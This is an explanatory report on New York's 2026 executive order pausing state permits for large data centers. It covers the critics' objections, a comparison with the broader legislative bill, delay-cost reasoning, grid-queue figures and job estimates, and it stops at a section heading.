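# Industry and think-tank criticism of New York's 2026 data center moratorium

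## What the order pauses, and who objected

New York's data center moratorium pauses certain state environmental permits for very large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, imposed it on July 14, 2026 by signing Executive Order No. 62 ("the order"), making New York the first US state with such a statewide pause. Trade associations, construction groups, a building-trades union and several think tanks immediately objected. Many of their objections depend on which projects the order covers and how long it lasts, and news reports have often gotten both wrong.

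A data center is a building, or a cluster of buildings, full of computers that store and process data for people elsewhere. Banks, streaming services and email providers have relied on data centers for decades, but artificial intelligence has made them larger. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months, and they must be close to one another to exchange data fast enough. Answering users' requests afterwards takes still more chips. Almost all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, so cooling them takes additional power and often water.

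Engineers measure a data center's size by the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). An average American home draws a little over one kilowatt, so a 50 MW data center at full load uses about as much electricity as 40,000 homes. *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a client note from the law firm Cuddy & Feder, estimates that such a facility typically covers at least 150,000 square feet. The industry loosely calls its largest sites "hyperscale", and the order in effect sets a 50 MW minimum for the term. Some proposals are far larger. In the western New York town of Alabama, the developer Stream US Data Centers wants to build 2.2 million square feet for $19 billion, according to Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026). In May, data center projects requesting a total of nearly 12 GW were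 waiting to connect to the state's grid.

### What the order covers

The fullest paraphrase of the order's definition is in Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), another law firm's client note. A data center falls under the order if its equipment meets three conditions together:

1. It has uninterruptible power supplies, specialized cooling or cybersecurity systems.
2. It provides data storage, cloud computing or content delivery around the clock.
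3. It consumes, or can consume, 50 MW or more.

Nearly any commercial data center meets the first two criteria, so in practice the third determines whether the order applies. "Can consume" refers to a facility's capacity rather than its actual use. Facilities on the same site or adjoining sites count as one, as Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) also notes, so a developer cannot avoid the moratorium by splitting a 90 MW campus into two adjacent 45 MW facilities. A developer can avoid it by building a smaller facility, an option Davis Polk suggested that clients consider.

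The order exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Research includes quantum computing and biomedical work; education includes accredited colleges and Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that supplies computing for academic AI research. The word "primarily" leaves some room for dispute. The order presumably exempts a chip factory's own computer hall but not a commercial operator that rents a few racks to a hospital.

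For everything else, the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), which issues the state's air and water permits, must set aside applications for discretionary permits to build or expand. A discretionary permit is one the agency may refuse or attach conditions to, rather than one it must grant to any applicant who meets fixed criteria. The halt covers new applications and any pending ones that DEC had not determined complete before July 14. That determination comes early and means only that the application contains what DEC needs to review it, so DEC may still deny the permit.

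Davis Polk notes that a project can still go ahead if it needs only a registration, or coverage under an existing general permit for water discharges, because DEC exercises no discretion over those. Local governments may also continue to grant their own zoning changes, site plans and building permits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) warns against reading the order as a blanket prohibition, since a large project that needs no discretionary approval from DEC may proceed. That is legally correct, but the exception is probably narrow, because a site of 50 MW or more usually has rows of diesel backup generators, which tend to require a state air permit.

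The order also helps DEC identify data centers that applicants don't describe as such. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, note that DEC may require an applicant to state in writing whether a project is a data center before it declares the application complete. They read the order as not affecting permit renewals for projects already under construction, but advise builders to confirm this with DEC.

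The order stops one agency from issuing one class of permit, which is narrower than the first headlines suggested. Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) opened by reporting that no large data centers could be built in the state for up to a year. For many big projects the result may well be the same, depending on which permits each still needs.

### A one-year pause with no end date

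Under the order, the pause lasts until the Department of Public Service (DPS), the staff of the state's utility regulator, submits a final generic environmental impact statement (GEIS) and its findings. A GEIS is a single study of a whole class of projects, made in place of a separate study for each. This one must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, and DPS must take public comment and hold a hearing before finishing it. Hochul's press release, which Orleans Hub printed in full, announced a pause of "up to one year" and estimated that the work "will take up to a year", but the order does not limit the pause to a year or require DPS to finish the study in that time.

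Phillips Lytle pointed out the mismatch on the day of the signing and predicted that it would unsettle developers. Davis Polk told clients that DEC would hold their applications "for an indefinite period". Kosek and Lee call the one-year figure "a target" but write in the same alert that the final statement is due within 12 months. The other firms' summaries don't list that deadline, but they do list a 12-month deadline for a separate DEC report on water withdrawals, which may be the source of the mistake.

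The order sets no deadline for the study that ends the pause, which is especially odd because it sets deadlines for so much else. State officials had 60 days to publish guidance for towns that negotiate with developers (the Community Investment Framework). They also had 60 days to form a working group on grid connections, which then had to report within 90 days of the order.

The pause lasts until DPS finishes its work. That could take nine months, or longer if DPS receives many comments or drafting is delayed, and nobody would have to renew the pause or vote on it. Hochul could also amend or revoke the order at any time. The one-year timeline is therefore a public commitment, backed by the governor's reputation, that developers cannot enforce. "Indefinite" is legally accurate, but it is not evidence that anyone in Albany intends a permanent ban, because the press release commits the state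 to lifting the pause once its standards are final.

### How Hochul came to sign it

The governor did not favor a moratorium at the start of the year. Her first move came in February, when the state's Public Service Commission opened a proceeding on how very large power users connect to the grid and who pays for it, as *Hochul moves to make data centers pay for grid upgrades* (2026) reported. In May she said that a "flat-out moratorium" was not on the table.

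Without waiting for Governor Hochul, legislators introduced the Responsible Data Center Development Act ("the Act") late on June 1. Bloomberg Government's *New York Moving One-Year Pause on Data Centers* (2026) reported that Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie confirmed the next day that the chamber meant to pass it. The article described the lawmakers as "election-wary" and noted that Hochul had still not backed a moratorium outright. On June 4 the Assembly passed the Act by 102 votes to 39 and the Senate by 44 to 16, according to Newsday. TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* gives the Senate vote as 43 to 17. Didi Barrett, who chairs the Assembly's energy committee and sponsored the bill there, told colleagues that residents were worried and confused about data centers and that the state should stop to look at "the whole phenomenon". Maine's legislature had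 also passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

After New York's legislature passes a bill, the governor's office calls for it in a batch with others, often months later. The law firm Mintz (2026) reported that on June 10 the official tracker did not yet show the Act as delivered. Environmental groups grew impatient, and on July 10, days after New Jersey's governor had signed three bills on electricity costs and data centers, they issued a press release. In the release, readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), Liz Moran of the environmental law group Earthjustice said that "platitudes" were not enough.

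Four days later Hochul signed the order at an event in Brooklyn. Her staff said the legislature's bill was complicated and needed time, according to Gothamist's *Hochul puts hold on large data centers in New York*, while an order could take effect the same day. Phillips Lytle describes the order as the outcome of talks between the governor and legislators. It amounts to a partial reversal within about two months, since the order is much milder than the Act.

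| | The order | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since July 14, 2026 | Passed June 4, 2026; takes effect on signature |
| Size at which the pause applies | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| What DEC may not issue | Discretionary permits | Any permit, certificate, registration, license or other approval |
| Projects spared | Those with a complete application before July 14 | Those under construction by the effective date; renewals and modifications |
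| Exempt uses | Manufacturing, research, education, medical care | Research facilities that a public research institution owns or controls |
| End of the pause | When DPS submits the GEIS and findings | One year after the effective date |
| Other duties | Agencies study and propose | Separate electric and water rates, renewable power quotas, wage rules, programs for host communities |

The Act is broader than the order in nearly every respect, but the two treat partly completed projects in opposite ways. If a developer has broken ground but still needs a discretionary permit, the order stops the project and the Act would let it proceed. If the developer has a complete application but has not broken ground, the order lets the project proceed and the Act would stop it. The exemptions also differ more than some lawyers have reported. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers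 in New York* (2026) says both measures exempt manufacturing, education and medical care, but the bill text published by the New York State Senate exempts only public research facilities.

The Act lifts its pause after 12 months but gives DEC 18 months to finish its own environmental report, so permits could resume six months before the report is done. Hochul's order avoids this by not setting a fixed end date.

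### Whether the Act became law

Some early coverage confused the order with the bill. 710 WOR's *NY Governor Hochul To Sign Data Centers Moratorium* (2026), a radio station's web story from July 14, reported that Hochul was expected to sign a bill that day. She signed the order and took no action on the bill.

*Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026) reported that Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the Act's Senate sponsor, was still pressing Hochul in late August to sign it because of its lower threshold. A group of legislators also toured proposed sites to rally support. Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, listed the Act among the bills still undecided at the start of September and noted that Hochul often leaves contentious bills until late in the year. In 2025, she did not decide on a medical aid in dying bill until mid-December.

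The largest batch of contentious decisions so far came in late November, when Hochul vetoed 21 bills and signed 40. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, highlights vetoes of bills on utilities' legal costs, homeowners' gardens and accuracy warnings for AI systems, but not the Act. As of early December there was no report of a signature or a veto, so the Act is most likely still pending. Hochul has until about the end of the year to decide. She could also sign it now in exchange for lawmakers' agreement to pass changes next year, as Clark says she did with at least five of the November bills. If the Act becomes law, its 20 MW threshold will apply in addition to the order.

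Hochul won a second full term as governor on November 3, defeating the Republican Bruce Blakeman, the Nassau County executive, as Associated Press' *Democrat Kathy Hochul wins reelection for governor in New York* (2026) reported. *Kathy Hochul re-elected New York governor, defeats Bruce Blakeman* (Campbell, Wuthmann and Kim, 2026) calls it an easy victory. Too many issues affect a governor's race for the result to serve as a referendum on data centers, but it means that no new governor will take office in January who could revoke the order.

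### Who the critics are

The objectors fall roughly into think tanks, which argue from a general outlook, and membership groups, whose members stand to lose business or work. The table lists the think tanks first.

| Critic | What it is | Interest or outlook |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | Think tank in Washington, DC | Free-market; prefers competitive electricity markets to state mandates |
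| Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) | Technology policy think tank in Washington, DC | Favors rapid adoption of new technology; technology companies are among its funders |
| Manhattan Institute | Think tank in New York City | Conservative and free-market; a regular critic of the state's taxes and energy policy |
| Data Center Coalition | National trade association | Represents companies that own, run or lease data centers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft among them |
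| NetChoice | National trade association of internet companies | Opposes most state regulation of technology and often sues to block it |
| Upstate United | Business advocacy group | Wants lower taxes and business costs upstate, where land for large sites is easier to find |
| Long Island Association | Regional business group | Speaks for Long Island employers |
| New York Building Congress | Construction industry association in New York City | Its members include contractors, engineers, developers and unions |
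| United Association | Plumbers' and pipefitters' union | Its members install the piping that cools data centers |

President Donald Trump and Blakeman, then still a candidate, attacked the pause as well.

The Data Center Coalition's members gain if New York believes that developers are about to leave, but that does not make their argument wrong, and they know firsthand how developers choose between states. The union is in a more awkward position than the trade associations because the order directs state officials to promote union labor agreements and prevailing wages on data center projects, which pipefitters want, but also delays the projects that would provide them.

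Law firms have been less vocal. Their client notes are the closest public readings of the order and brought the missing deadline to light. The firms write for developers and lenders and have reason to keep them alert to risk, so their summaries of the text deserve more weight than their predictions of trouble.

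## How a one-year pause could lose projects for good

Critics of the pause most often predict that developers will take their projects to other states and stay there after it ends. The fullest version of this argument is in *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, a July 2026 article in the real-estate publication Commercial Observer that quotes lawyers and builders.

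Nina Roket, co-managing partner of the law firm Olshan, says that data center deals take years to make and that "if anything is going to halt a deal, it's uncertainty". An operator that doesn't know what conditions it will work under cannot settle on a site or raise money, Roket says, so the deal goes to another state. Brent Gilfedder, a partner at King & Spalding, asks why a developer who hopes to start construction in two or three years would pursue a New York site now. Carlo Scissura, who heads the New York Building Congress, hopes for a short pause but fears that states already building will get the jobs and the tax base. Jay Neveloff, a real-estate lawyer at HSF Kramer, says in Commercial Observer's *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* that any state that stands in the way of progress "will be left behind".

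The first article compares New York with the two leading states, using figures from Cleanview, a company that tracks large data centers whose power capacity it can identify.

| | Operating data centers | Operating capacity | Planned projects | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 371 | 17,378 MW | 438 | 36,406 MW |
| Texas | 129 | 7,036 MW | 241 | 98,633 MW |
| New York | 9 | 205 MW | 25 | 9,797 MW |

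New York has less than 1% of the three states' operating capacity but about 7% of their planned capacity. In its client note *New York's AI Data Center Moratorium*, the law firm Foley & Lardner expects only a modest direct effect on national growth, because New York has not been among the busiest markets for new hyperscale construction. The stakes are larger for New York itself, where the planned projects, if they are real, would multiply existing capacity almost fifty times.

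### Where the pause enters

A developer first looks for land near a strong transmission line, with access to fiber-optic cable and, depending on the cooling system, water. The developer often takes an option on the land before buying it and may hold options in several states at once. Foley & Lardner says developers now weigh state and local politics at this stage, along with power, taxes and labor.

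The developer then asks for power, and the order doesn't stop any part of that process. The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's grid, keeps an interconnection queue of projects waiting for study and connection. NYISO MMU's *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026), from the unit that monitors NYISO's markets, describes the process for large users. A project must join the queue if it would draw more than 10 MW from the high-voltage network or more than 80 MW from local lines. NYISO studies the project's effect on the network, its Operating Committee approves the study, and the developer negotiates a connection agreement with the utility that owns the lines.

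Local and state permits can proceed at the same time, and the order directly blocks only DEC's discretionary permits. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), the order also temporarily bars state environmental reviews of individual projects. If that is right, a developer can't complete the review during the pause and loses all of that time.

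Next, the developer needs a tenant and a lender. Many developers build for one large customer and borrow against its lease. In July, TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that now develops AI data centers, signed a 20-year lease with the AI company Anthropic for a site in Kentucky. *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* (Skibell, 2026) valued the deal at $19 billion. A tenant that needs computing power in 2029 wants a delivery date, and a lender wants to see permits. A developer that doesn't know when it will get its permits can't satisfy either one, which is the problem Roket describes.

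Developers are reluctant to order transformers, switchgear and generators, which have long lead times, until financing is in place. Construction comes after both steps. A year without permits can therefore delay a project by more than a year if other buyers take the manufacturers' next production slots. For projects with signed contracts, Kosek and Lee advise owners and contractors to check who pays for delays before a late permit leads to a dispute.

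### What a year's delay costs

As an illustration, suppose a data center's permits take 12 months and its grid work takes 48, and the two run at the same time. The data center can't open until both are finished, so a 12-month pause that stretches the permits to 24 months may not delay the opening.

Construction makes the schedule tighter, because it can't start without permits. If building takes 24 months, then permits and building together take 36, which leaves 12 months of slack before the power arrives. A 12-month pause uses up exactly that slack, and every month after that delays the opening by a month:

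*Delay to opening = length of the pause − slack (or zero, if the slack is larger)*

A project that already has power loses the full year, because it has no other wait that could overlap with the pause. Commercial Observer notes that some developers plan to generate their own electricity instead of waiting for the grid, and they lose the full year too.

The article cites developers' already long waits for power as a reason the pause will drive them away. But a project can wait for power and for the pause to end at the same time, so the longer its wait for the grid, the less the pause matters to it.

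If the pause delays a project, the developer loses money even if it stays in New York. At a 10% discount rate, a project worth $1 billion today is worth $909 million ($1 billion ÷ 1.10) if all its costs and income move back a year, a loss of about 9%. A developer that has already paid for land and equipment loses more, because only its income moves back. If it has spent $1 billion to earn income with a present value of $1.2 billion, a year's delay cuts that value to $1.09 billion and the profit from $200 million to $91 million.

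New York loses the project for good only if the delay makes a rival site the better choice or the tenant leaves. A year's delay would move the project if the developer's next-best site is worth $950 million, but not if it is worth $900 million. A pause that everyone knows will last one year therefore loses only the projects for which New York's advantage was less than about 9%. Moving also takes time. If the rival site would open two years after the original New York date, it would have to be worth more than $1.1 billion, before accounting for that delay, to justify the move.

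Now suppose nobody knows when the pause will end. The developer estimates a 50% chance that it lasts 12 months, a 25% chance that it lasts 24 months and a 25% chance that it lasts 36 months.

| Pause | Expected value of the project |
|---|---|
| None | $1,000 million |
| 12 months, known in advance | $909 million |
| Unknown length, 21 months on average | $849 million |
| Unknown length, and the tenant leaves after 18 months | $691 million |

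The third row is lower than the second only because the average wait is longer, and a pause fixed at 21 months would cost about the same. In the last row, uncertainty itself lowers the project's value because the tenant's deadline falls among the possible end dates. This row assumes that losing the tenant takes away 40% of the project's remaining value. The $900 million rival site, which was a worse choice than New York under a known one-year pause, is now clearly the better one.

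This supports Roket's emphasis on uncertainty, and it means that the order's lack of a deadline may do more harm than the announced one-year pause. How much more depends on how likely developers think an overrun is, and they have some reason to doubt that the pause will end on time. In June the western New York city of North Tonawanda extended its own data center moratorium by a year (Kassahun, 2026, *North Tonawanda approves one-year moratorium extension amid AI facility concerns*). However, some of the uncertainty predates the order. Kosek and Lee point out that DPS is doing its study within the grid-connection proceeding that began in February. That proceeding had already left developers unsure what a connection would cost them.

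The delay and the uncertainty also affect different projects. An advanced project suffers most from the delay, but it is expensive to move because its developer has already spent money on the site and has a place in the queue. A project still at the site-selection stage may lose nothing from the delay, since it wouldn't need a state permit for a year or more, but its developer can move elsewhere at little expense. Permanent losses would therefore come mostly from early projects whose developers doubt the pause will end on schedule or fear the rules that will follow. Gilfedder's hypothetical developer is in this group.

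### How long large users wait for power

The 48-month grid wait in the example is an assumption. Commercial Observer cites wait times from RMI, an energy nonprofit, but they are for power plants and storage projects, which feed electricity into the grid. According to RMI, the average wait rose from under two years in 2008 to almost five by 2024, and only 19% of the projects that requested a connection between 2000 and 2019 were operating by the end of 2024. These figures can't replace the assumption because data centers draw electricity from the grid, and in New York they go through the separate process for large users.

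There are fewer figures for large users. NYISO MMU counts about 500 MW that entered service in New York in the past decade, mostly cryptocurrency mines, compared with more than 12 GW in the queue in March 2026. Most of that 12 GW joined in 2025, so it is too early to calculate a meaningful completion rate. The report gives no average wait, but it warns that some large projects can be built faster than the new power plants needed to supply them. If large users in New York wait much less than five years, correcting the article's mistake helps the critics, because a shorter wait for a grid connection makes the pause more likely to delay projects.

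The best available estimate of completion comes from NYISO. In July 2025, the 29 large projects in its queue totaled nearly 6,055 MW, and NYISO expected up to roughly 2,500 to 4,000 MW of that to be on the system by 2035. That is 41% to 66% of the total, well above RMI's 19% for power plants. This added load would also be at least five times what large users added in the past decade, so the critics are right that New York had growth to lose.

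A developer that leaves New York for another state joins the back of the queue for a grid connection there, unless it already has a place. Wang (2025), in *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*, put the Texas queue for large users at about 226 GW, 73% of it for data centers. In Virginia, the utility Dominion has 70 GW waiting, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*, and Google has estimated in testimony that Dominion would need about 233 substations to connect it all.

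Other states also can't offer the certainty that Gilfedder's argument depends on. Zafar (2026), in *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*, counted 14 states that had floated similar bans. Foley & Lardner names Virginia among the states considering restrictions, and Beveridge & Diamond lists a Texas moratorium pending a state audit, dated August 3, among the measures other states are considering or drafting. Texas Governor Greg Abbott had already called in June for sweeping regulation of the state's data centers. New York is the riskier choice for now because its pause is in force, while these are mostly proposals. But the difference in risk is smaller than Gilfedder implies, and it will narrow if other states follow New York.

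### How much was in the pipeline

The amount New York could lose depends on how much developers were really going to build, and the published counts measure different things.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Nearly 12 GW, May 2026 | Data center requests in NYISO's queue, according to the order |
| 12,670 MW in 51 projects, May 2026 | All large users in NYISO's queue, factories included |
| 9,797 MW in 25 projects | Planned data centers with a capacity that Cleanview could identify |
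| $10 billion | Data center projects due by 2030, according to the trade publication Bisnow |

The first two figures probably describe much the same list. DLA Piper quotes the order as saying that more than 8 GW of data center requests entered the queue in 2025. NYISO MMU gives the same figure for all large users that applied that year, so the order may count some factories as data centers. Cleanview's total may be lower because it leaves out factories and projects with no known capacity. Another count, of about 30 applications, probably also covers only data centers, since it is close to Cleanview's 25 projects and well below the queue's 51.

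The $10 billion figure doesn't fit with any of these. Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk* used it in June, and it appeared again in the headline of the outlet's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Spread over Cleanview's 9,797 MW, it comes to about $1 million per MW. Stream's 500 MW project in the town of Alabama costs $38 million per MW, and its $19 billion total is almost twice the supposed statewide figure. Even the earlier version of that project, which Rochester Beacon's *STAMP project faces new legal challenge* (2025) priced at $6.3 billion, would have made up most of the $10 billion. The figure must cover a much smaller set of projects, perhaps those with published prices and opening dates when someone first added them up, so it is not a usable estimate of what the order halted.

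Another problem with all the megawatt counts is that a place in the queue doesn't commit a developer to build. Requesting power costs little compared with building a data center, so developers apply before they have a tenant or financing. Some apply in several places for one planned facility and build wherever they get power first. Each request counts in full, so a 300 MW project with applications in three states adds 900 MW to the national total. Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* calls these "phantom" loads and notes that Texas has passed a law to discourage them.

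NYISO's market monitor acknowledges that NYISO can't predict how many queued projects developers will build. The queue grew from six large projects in 2022 to 48 at the end of 2025, according to JD Supra's *NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process*, and such rapid growth probably brought in more speculative projects. Only one of the 51 projects on the May list was under construction. If NYISO's 2025 forecast range still held, about 5 to 8 GW of the 12 GW would come into use by 2035.

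Duplicate requests make later departures hard to interpret. A developer that drops its New York application and builds in Texas may have preferred Texas all along, in which case New York has lost only an entry in a queue. Or it may have been undecided until July, in which case the moratorium may have driven the project away. Its announcement would look the same either way, so critics and supporters will be able to interpret it as they like.

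### Building smaller, or later

A developer that doesn't want to wait or leave can build below the threshold. Gilfedder expects some to choose "30, 40, or 49 megawatts", and Commercial Observer compares this with apartment developers in the state who stop at 99 units to avoid wage rules attached to a tax break. DataBank's expansion in Orangeburg, north of New York City, is an existing project of that size. RCBJ's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers* quotes DataBank's lawyer as saying that the new phase needs 15 MW and that the whole site stays under 50. However, DataBank chose that size before the order, so it did not downsize in response.

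For the largest projects, shrinking to 49 MW to avoid the order would give up most of the capacity the developer wanted. The 25 planned New York projects that Cleanview tracks average about 390 MW, roughly eight times as much. The order also counts adjoining facilities together, so a developer that split a project into smaller buildings would have to spread them across separate sites. That would be easier for a company that answers users' AI requests than for one that trains models and needs its chips in one place. If Hochul signs the Act, its pause would still cover a 49 MW building, because it starts at 20 MW.

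Commercial Observer also includes an argument that waiting might help. Jared Dubrowsky of the insurance firm Howden US expects data centers to shrink, as computers have, until they fit in a shipping container, and thinks some facilities now planned "will be antiquated before they're finished". If he is right, a state that pauses might avoid a few unwanted buildings.

Spending forecasts in the same article suggest the opposite. In mid-2025 Goldman Sachs projected that the largest cloud companies would invest $1.15 trillion over the three years from 2025 to 2027. About a year later it thought they could invest $1.1 trillion in 2027 alone. Computers have been shrinking for decades while data centers have grown, because people find more uses for computing as it gets cheaper. A weaker version of Dubrowsky's point is more plausible. New chips need different cooling and wiring, so a building designed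 a year later may suit them better. But a developer that expected the benefits of a later design to outweigh the losses from waiting could have waited without an order from the governor.

### What has happened to projects since July

The pause was still in force in October, when Hochul promoted it at a farm in Dutchess County (*Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers*, 2026). By early December, no developer appears to have publicly withdrawn a New York project, moved it to another state or cut it below 50 MW because of the order. This is mildly reassuring for the state, but it is weak evidence about the early projects most at risk, because a company that drops New York from its list of possible sites has no reason to announce it.

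Stream's project in Alabama is in an industrial park known as STAMP, next to the reservation of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation. The Nation and the Sierra Club sued in July 2025 over the environmental review of an earlier, $6.3 billion version. Stream withdrew that version and later proposed a new one, according to Orleans Hub's *Allies of Tonawanda Seneca Nation strongly oppose 'monstrous data center'*.

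On July 13, the day before Hochul signed the order, the hydrogen company Plug Power said it was going ahead with the $142 million sale of its STAMP property to Stream. It had moved the final deadline back to March 31, 2027 because of regulatory issues. WSKG's *Plug Power sells land to Stream Data Centers* (2026) reports Stream had already committed more than $21 million, and that Plug's chief executive, Jose Luis Crespo, opposed a moratorium that would slow projects already underway.

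Stream was also buying a Plug site in Texas for up to $76.5 million, with equipment for a 164 MW grid connection. According to RBN Energy, up to $26.5 million of that price depends on how much power the Texas grid operator finally approves, which gives an idea of how much a secure connection is worth to a developer. The companies announced the Texas sale before the order, and TeraWulf's Kentucky lease came a week before that, so neither deal could have been a response to the order. But both show that developers with New York projects can invest elsewhere.

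Stream still wants to build at STAMP, but sources disagree about whether the order has stopped work there. *Allies of the Tonawanda Seneca respond to NY moratorium on data centers* (2026), by Allies of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation, says that DEC had not declared Stream's application complete, which would put it on hold. A December headline from Compute Forecast, *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project*, suggests that the project was exempt, though no exemption in the order obviously fits a 500 MW commercial data center.

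TeraWulf is also still pursuing its data center at a former coal plant on Cayuga Lake in the town of Lansing. In November it replaced its plan for four buildings with one for a single building of about 332,000 square feet, and it aims to file updated plans and studies in February. *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026) reported that the redesign cuts the floor area by about 42% but leaves the power at up to 300 MW. TeraWulf is therefore not trying to get below the threshold. The new cooling system would not routinely draw water from the lake or discharge into it, which might reduce the number of state water permits the project needs. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026) reported that the order would affect the project, but opponents in readMedia's *VICTORY* (2026) called this unclear.

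The town may be a bigger obstacle for TeraWulf than the state. Lansing's board voted 3–2 in November for a zoning change that would bar data centers, but landowners filed a written protest. If the signers own at least 20% of the affected land, state law requires three-quarters of the board to approve the change, so the 3–2 vote would not be enough.

In Massena, near the St. Lawrence River, local politics have favored the developer. The town board rejected a six-month moratorium, according to North Country Now's *Massena town board split on future of data centers in North Country*. It then voted 3–2 in September to clear the way for a 635 MW data center, New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026) reported. The proposal was still pending in early December, when the board heard more than two and a half hours of public comment, some of it supportive,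 according to North Country Now's *Data center proposal finds moderate support*. These votes can't replace a DEC permit, but they do show a developer and a town using the pause to settle local questions, as a project with some slack in its schedule would be expected to do.

Some towns have added their own pauses. The Town of Tonawanda, near Buffalo, unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium in August, according to WKBW's *Town of Tonawanda approves one-year moratorium on data centers* (2026). A $2 billion project on River Road there had run into delays by early June, before either the legislature or the governor had acted, Kassahun (2026) reported in *Developer*. Orangetown, which includes Orangeburg, passed a moratorium later in August but left out DataBank's pending expansion, which annoyed some residents, according to Guerra's *Hudson Valley residents dissatisfied with data center moratorium*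 (2026). If a project in one of these towns fails, it will be hard to tell how much the state order contributed.

No lawsuit against the order itself has been publicly reported. *TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests* (2026) reported that a TeraWulf subsidiary has taken the town of Lansing to court, accusing it of mishandling requests for public records and breaking the state's open-meetings law.

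## Jobs, wages and tax revenue

Fox Business' *New York becomes first state to freeze new AI data centers*, published on July 14, the day of the signing, warned that construction jobs, tax revenue and billions of dollars in investment could go to competing states. The article attributes most of this to unnamed critics. The only critic it quotes is Dan Diorio, head of state policy at the Data Center Coalition, who told the trade publication Data Center Knowledge that "investments, jobs and economic activity" would "flow elsewhere". The coalition had not answered Fox Business' request for comment by publication. Neither Diorio nor the article estimated how many jobs New York would lose.

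Construction groups were more specific about who would lose work. Marc Herbst, who runs the Long Island Contractors' Association, said that "real work disappears for our members", who build the roads and power lines that data centers need (WSHU, *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium*). Mark McManus, president of the United Association, the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said the moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs" (The New York Times, *New York Enacts Nation's First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026). Stacey Sikes, acting head of the Long Island Association, told Hughes and Chayes (*Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*, 2026) that investment would go elsewhere because the global AI race would continue without New York.

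McManus leads a national union. If a project moves from New York to Pennsylvania, the union's New York members lose work and its Pennsylvania members gain it, so the New York locals have more at stake than the union as a whole.

In its *Statement on New York State Imposing a Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), the New York Building Congress claimed that "every trade and specialty is united" against the pause. That is roughly true of construction. Newsday (2026) reported that in June Gary LaBarbera, who leads the 200,000-worker statewide council of building trades unions, praised the Act's labor standards but strongly opposed its moratorium. But Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) describes a split within the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation. The building trades champion data centers, while some other members expect AI to eventually take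 their jobs.

### How long each benefit lasts

The critics tend to list jobs and taxes together, but some of these benefits last a year and others last decades.

| Benefit | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Construction jobs | 12 to 18 months for one building; five years or more for a campus |
| Permanent jobs | As long as the data center operates |
| Jobs at suppliers and local businesses | Mostly as long as construction; a smaller number continue |
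| Tax revenue | As long as the data center operates, but exemptions can cancel much of it in the early years |

The most thorough public estimate of these jobs comes from Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. In 2024 the Virginia legislature's audit commission, JLARC, estimated that the industry contributes about 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion of economic output a year, each a little over 1% of the state's total.

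JLARC hired the Weldon Cooper Center at the University of Virginia to make the estimate. It ran average data center spending for fiscal years 2021 to 2023 through IMPLAN, a commercial model of how industries buy from one another. In the model, a developer pays an electrical contractor, the contractor buys cable and pays electricians, and the electricians spend their wages in restaurants and shops. Jobs at the data center or on the building site are "direct", and the rest are at suppliers or at businesses where workers spend their pay.

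| Virginia, annual average | Construction | Operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 59,000 | 15,000 | 74,000 |
| Direct jobs only | 35,000 | 4,400 | 39,400 |
| Labor income | $4.3 billion | $1.2 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Economic output | $6.4 billion | $2.7 billion | $9.1 billion |

Construction accounts for 80% of the jobs. JLARC concludes that Virginia has to keep building data centers to maintain the same economic benefit. The figure of 4,400 direct operations jobs excludes contractors who work full time at the sites, such as electricians and security guards. With those contractors included, JLARC's staff counted just over 8,000 permanent jobs in the world's largest data center market.

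Models of this kind count gross jobs, so an electrician who wires a data center counts in full even if they would otherwise have wired a hospital. Virginia would therefore probably have lost fewer than 74,000 jobs without the industry, especially in years when builders were short of workers. But the industry has grown since 2023. NVTC (2026), a report from Northern Virginia's technology trade association, puts the 2025 total at more than 112,000 jobs, again including those at suppliers and those supported by workers' spending.

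The Data Center Coalition cites the 74,000 figure as evidence of the industry's value. A policy brief from George Mason University (2026) calls data centers "a major construction employer and a modest operations employer" and warns that either side misleads readers when it quotes only one of the two numbers.

New York would probably get less economic benefit from each project than Virginia does. Virginia has a steady run of data center projects, so construction crews can move from one site to the next without leaving the state, and suppliers of cooling and electrical equipment have opened plants nearby. New York has only nine large data centers, so its crews might have to travel for work when a project ends, and more of the equipment would come from other states. Supplier jobs also depend only partly on where a data center is built, because a New York manufacturer can sell switchgear to a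 project in Ohio.

### How many jobs one data center brings

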